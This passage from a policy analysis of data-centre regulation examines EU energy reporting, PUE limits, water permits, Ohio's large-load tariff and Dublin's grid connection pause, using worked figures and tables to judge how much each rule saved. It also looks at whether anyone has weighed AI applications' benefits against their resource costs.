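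Concerns about confidentiality then compromised the second round, according to the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). The Netherlands published its figures more openly than any other member state, which exposed persistent problems with their quality. This is a small success for disclosure, because outsiders need to see the figures to find mistakes in them.

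Partial figures can also mislead. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* bases its 87% figure on the roughly 36% of eligible sites that reported. Operators with good figures have more reason to report them, so the share across all sites may be lower. If the other 64% used as much energy per site and got half of it from renewables, the overall share would be about 63%.

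None of this shows whether the scheme has saved electricity. Its first data cover 2023, so it has no earlier baseline, and a change in the total could come from a change in who reports. In its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026), the lobby group DIGITALEUROPE calls performance standards premature and asks for a phased approach based on evidence. Its argument is less convincing because it also proposed keeping individual sites' figures confidential.

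### Why a PUE limit isn't a cap

Suppose a country's computing equipment uses 1 TWh a year and its data centres have an average PUE of 1.5, so they use 1.5 TWh in total. The government sets a limit of 1.2 and everyone complies:

| | Computing (TWh) | PUE | Total (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| After the limit | 1.00 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| After computing grows by 25% | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.50 |

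The limit cuts electricity use by 20%, but growth in computing then cancels the saving, even though every data centre still complies. If computing grew by 17% a year, the rate at which data centres' electricity use rose worldwide in 2025, this would take less than a year and a half. The country's data centres would still use less electricity than the 1.875 TWh they would have used without the limit. But starting from a PUE of 1.2, tighter limits could save at most another 17%, even if they eliminated all overhead.

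Real limits may save less than this, because many large data centres already nearly meet them. Onitiu and colleagues put national targets in China, Singapore and Germany at about 1.2 to 1.3, while EU data centres above 10 megawatts report an average of 1.21. Limits should have more effect on small, old sites and those in hot places, though China sets different targets for its warmer and cooler regions.

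A fall in PUE after a limit takes effect isn't enough to show that the limit worked, because average PUE has also fallen as operators moved to larger, better-run buildings. Researchers would have to compare regulated sites with similar unregulated ones. Germany's rule is too new to judge.

### Water permits and recycled water

A water permit can limit how much water a data centre takes each day or require a cooling system that evaporates less. A reuse rule requires the data centre to use treated wastewater instead of drinking water. *Water & Data Centers* recommends building data centres next to recycled-water plants and making developers pay for any expansion of the water system.

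Using recycled water in data centres reduces demand on the drinking supply, but it can leave less water in rivers. A typical large data centre consumes 74% of the water it takes. If it takes a million litres of treated wastewater a day, 740,000 litres evaporate that the treatment plant might otherwise have released into a river, and a town downstream may have relied on that water. If the plant discharges into the sea, no town downstream loses water.

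The Santiago court ruling is the best example so far of a water condition changing a project, since Google dropped its water-cooled design afterwards. Around Atlanta, developers have scaled back many of their largest water requests, but it isn't clear how much of that was due to rules. In both cases, the saving is the difference between an earlier plan and a later one. Measuring an actual saving would require meter readings from a working data centre before and after a permit condition took effect or a recycled-water pipe was installed. Electricity use would also have to be compared, because reducing evaporation often means using more power for cooling.

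### Ohio makes data centres pay for what they reserve

When a utility builds for demand that never arrives, its other customers can end up paying. The Kentucky Energy Planning and Inventory Commission's *Data Centers in Kentucky* (2026) describes a power plant that regulators approved in 1978 and that opened in 1990, after the expected growth had not occurred. The regulators refused to let the utility charge customers for a quarter of the plant, which they have rarely done. A large-user tariff establishes, before construction begins, who will pay.

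AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped accepting new data-centre connections in March 2023. Requests reached about 30 gigawatts, roughly three times New York City's peak demand. In July 2025 the state regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered a tariff for data centres as part of a settlement. It applies to new ones of 25 megawatts or more, and the Kentucky commission lists the main terms:

- The developer pays $10,000 to $100,000 for a study of its connection.
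- It signs a 12-year contract with a four-year ramp-up period.
- It pays for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less.
- It provides collateral, and owes three years of minimum charges if it leaves early.

A developer that reserves 300 megawatts but needs only 100 would have to pay for 255. According to the law firm Vorys, developers must also name a site they control, and must repay all construction costs if they cancel or delay by more than a year.

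Requests fell quickly. By September 2025 developers had paid for studies of only 13 gigawatts, according to slides by AEP (2025), the utility's parent company. Tomich (2026) reports that the total was down to 5.6 gigawatts by February 2026. In Great Britain, by contrast, the queue of contracted demand, which includes all kinds of customers, grew from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, according to the regulator Ofgem (2025).

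Many of the projects behind the drop in Ohio would never have gone ahead, so the drop doesn't mean that the tariff saved 24 gigawatts of electricity. But the tariff can keep utilities from building power plants and lines for those projects.

It will take years to find out how well the tariff protects other customers. The Kentucky commission reports that no material costs from failed projects had shifted to these customers, but AEP expected the new data centres to start increasing their load only in 2031. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* for now exempts data centres that already had service or a contract. In August 2026 PUCO (2026) also ordered data centres returning to the utility's default supply to pay the full cost of the energy bought for them.

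The tariff may even encourage overbuilding. AEP multiplied the 13 gigawatts of study requests by 85% and used the result, 11.1 gigawatts, in its demand forecast for PJM, the regional grid operator. Customers must pay for that share, but they may draw much less. If only the remaining 5.6 gigawatts go ahead, the same method gives 4.8 gigawatts. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2026), whose members help pay for the grid, complained that AEP was using the tariff to raise its forecast by over 40% per data centre. The association has an interest in lower bills, but it was right about some of AEP Ohio's other forecasts. Its *AEP Slashes Forecasts After OMA Challenge* (2026) reports that the utility cut those by as much as 33% after the regulator's staff agreed that several were significantly overstated.

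Virginia acted much later in its boom. In November 2025 its regulator approved 14-year contracts and minimum charges for data centres above 25 megawatts. A 2026 law also lets the regulator shift some of the cost of securing generating capacity from homes to data centres, which it expects to lower the average household bill by about $0.52 a month. Forecasts filed with the regulator had shown bills rising by $14 to $37 a month by 2040, partly because of data centres. The law covers only one part of those costs, but the Kentucky commission's advice to set the rules before utilities build seems sound.

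### Dublin's pause on new connections

In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to connect a data centre only if the electricity system could cope with it. *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, by the law firm William Fry, explains that the regulator rejected a moratorium as inappropriate but set criteria that amounted to one. The grid operator EirGrid then told companies that it would connect no new data centres around Dublin until at least 2028, according to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*. The risk of blackouts, much more than emissions, prompted the restrictions.

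The CSO, Ireland's statistics office, publishes metered electricity use for the whole country:

| Year | Data centres (GWh) | Growth | Share of Irish electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,030 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

Irish data centres used 91% more electricity in 2025 than in 2021 and accounted for 81% of the growth in the country's demand. The pause stopped new connections, but companies that already had a connection or a contract could keep adding servers.

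The pause probably slowed the growth of data centres' electricity use in Ireland. Use rose by 1,261 GWh in 2022 but by only 690 GWh in 2025, when data centres worldwide were growing faster than Ireland's. If use had kept rising by 1,261 GWh a year, it would have reached 9,056 GWh in 2025. Actual use was 15% lower, but that is only a rough guide to the pause's effect because energy prices and demand for computing also changed in those years.

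Some developers sought to build their own gas power plants because they couldn't connect to the grid in Dublin, according to the Business Post's *Cabinet row sparked by surge in data centre gas requests*. The Irish Examiner's *Data centre demands for gas connections 'could damage Ireland's emissions targets'* found that requests had risen every year from 2019 to 2021, so the pause can't be the whole explanation. By June 2025, 11 data centres had gas contracts and 15 more were waiting, according to The Irish Times' *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (2025). The gas network's operator had refused to sign new contracts since a government policy statement in July 2022, and the 11 were using only a fraction of the capacity they had reserved. So much less extra gas was burned than the number of requests suggests.

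In December 2025 the regulator, the CRU, replaced the pause with a requirement that new data centres provide enough generation or storage to match their maximum demand. Within six years, they must also meet 80% of their annual use with additional Irish renewable power. The CRU has noted that the generation requirement may increase demand for gas, according to Philip Lee's *CRU Proposed Direction On Interruptible Gas Connections* (2026). In 2026 the CRU proposed a rule that would let the gas network cut off large new users when supplies are tight. EirGrid forecasts that data centres' electricity use will rise by about 55%, from 9.4 TWh in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034, though the CSO's metered figure for 2025 is 7.7 TWh.

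### Did the projects go elsewhere?

AEP also operates in Texas, where its contracted demand from large users rose from 13 gigawatts in autumn 2025 to 36 in early 2026, according to Utility Dive. That rise of 23 gigawatts is close to the 24 that disappeared from the Ohio queue, but the similar totals don't establish that the tariff sent the projects to Texas.

The figures don't support the claim that Ohio's rules pushed projects to Texas. Ohio's original total counted requests, many of them speculative, while the Texas total counts projects backed by agreements. Developers often apply in several states at once, so a company might have dropped an Ohio request because it already preferred its Texas site. Texas also has rules for large users. To measure relocation, researchers would have to track individual projects by developer, size and date.

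The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that the tariff treats the utility's most promising customers as liabilities and that the Ohio Supreme Court should overturn it. The tariff may well have deterred some serious developers, but 5.6 gigawatts of projects remained after it took effect.

Peter Lantry of the data-centre company Equinix, who has an interest in easier grid connections, told The Irish Times that Ireland was "no longer on the radar" for companies wanting to invest in data centres. Dublin was still Europe's second-largest data-centre cluster in early 2025, with 1,150 megawatts in operation against London's 1,189, according to KPMG's *Ireland's data centre policy reset*. Both could be true, because companies decided to build the existing centres before the pause.

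### How much delay did the pauses cause?

Ohio's pause lasted 28 months and Dublin's about four years, but some projects would have waited for power anyway. The Kentucky commission estimates that a large data centre takes as little as 12 to 18 months to design, permit and build, while a major transmission upgrade takes three to five years and a new gas plant four to six. A developer who applied in Ohio in March 2023 and needed a new transmission line might not have had power until sometime between 2026 and 2028, even without the pause.

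The rule is easier to blame for the delay where power was already available or a company could supply its own. Equinix had approval for a gas connection in Ireland but couldn't build it because its application to join the electricity grid had been terminated. Lantry also said that some existing data centres were nearly full. The loss to users is harder to establish, because a business that can't rent servers in Dublin can often rent them in another country.

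The IEA suggests connecting data centres to the grid sooner if they agree to use less power when it is strained. This would suit training runs that can stop for an hour better than chatbots that people expect to answer at once.

### Has anyone weighed the benefits against the costs?

Tariffs and pauses don't require officials to decide whether an AI application is worth the resources it uses. Bashir and colleagues' benefit–cost evaluation does, and several organisations have done parts of that work:

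- **Google** measured the electricity, water and emissions of a typical prompt. It didn't put a value on the answer or compare it with another way of getting the same information.
- **The IEA** estimates that AI could cut energy costs in energy-intensive industries by 3 to 10 percentage points. This is a potential saving, and the agency doesn't set it against the social costs of the AI involved.
- **New York** ordered a study of data centres' effects during its pause. It covers mostly costs, and they belong to buildings that run many kinds of software.
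- **Kentucky's commission** examined who should pay for new power plants and lines. It took for granted that the state should have data centres.

None of these compares an application's benefits with its full costs, or with how people did the job before. A company could start with one narrow use, such as answering customers' billing questions. It already knows how many staff hours and repeat calls the old system took, and it could ask its AI supplier how much electricity and water each resolved question uses. The supplier would have to volunteer those figures, because none of the jurisdictions Ebert and colleagues compared makes companies publish the energy used for inference.
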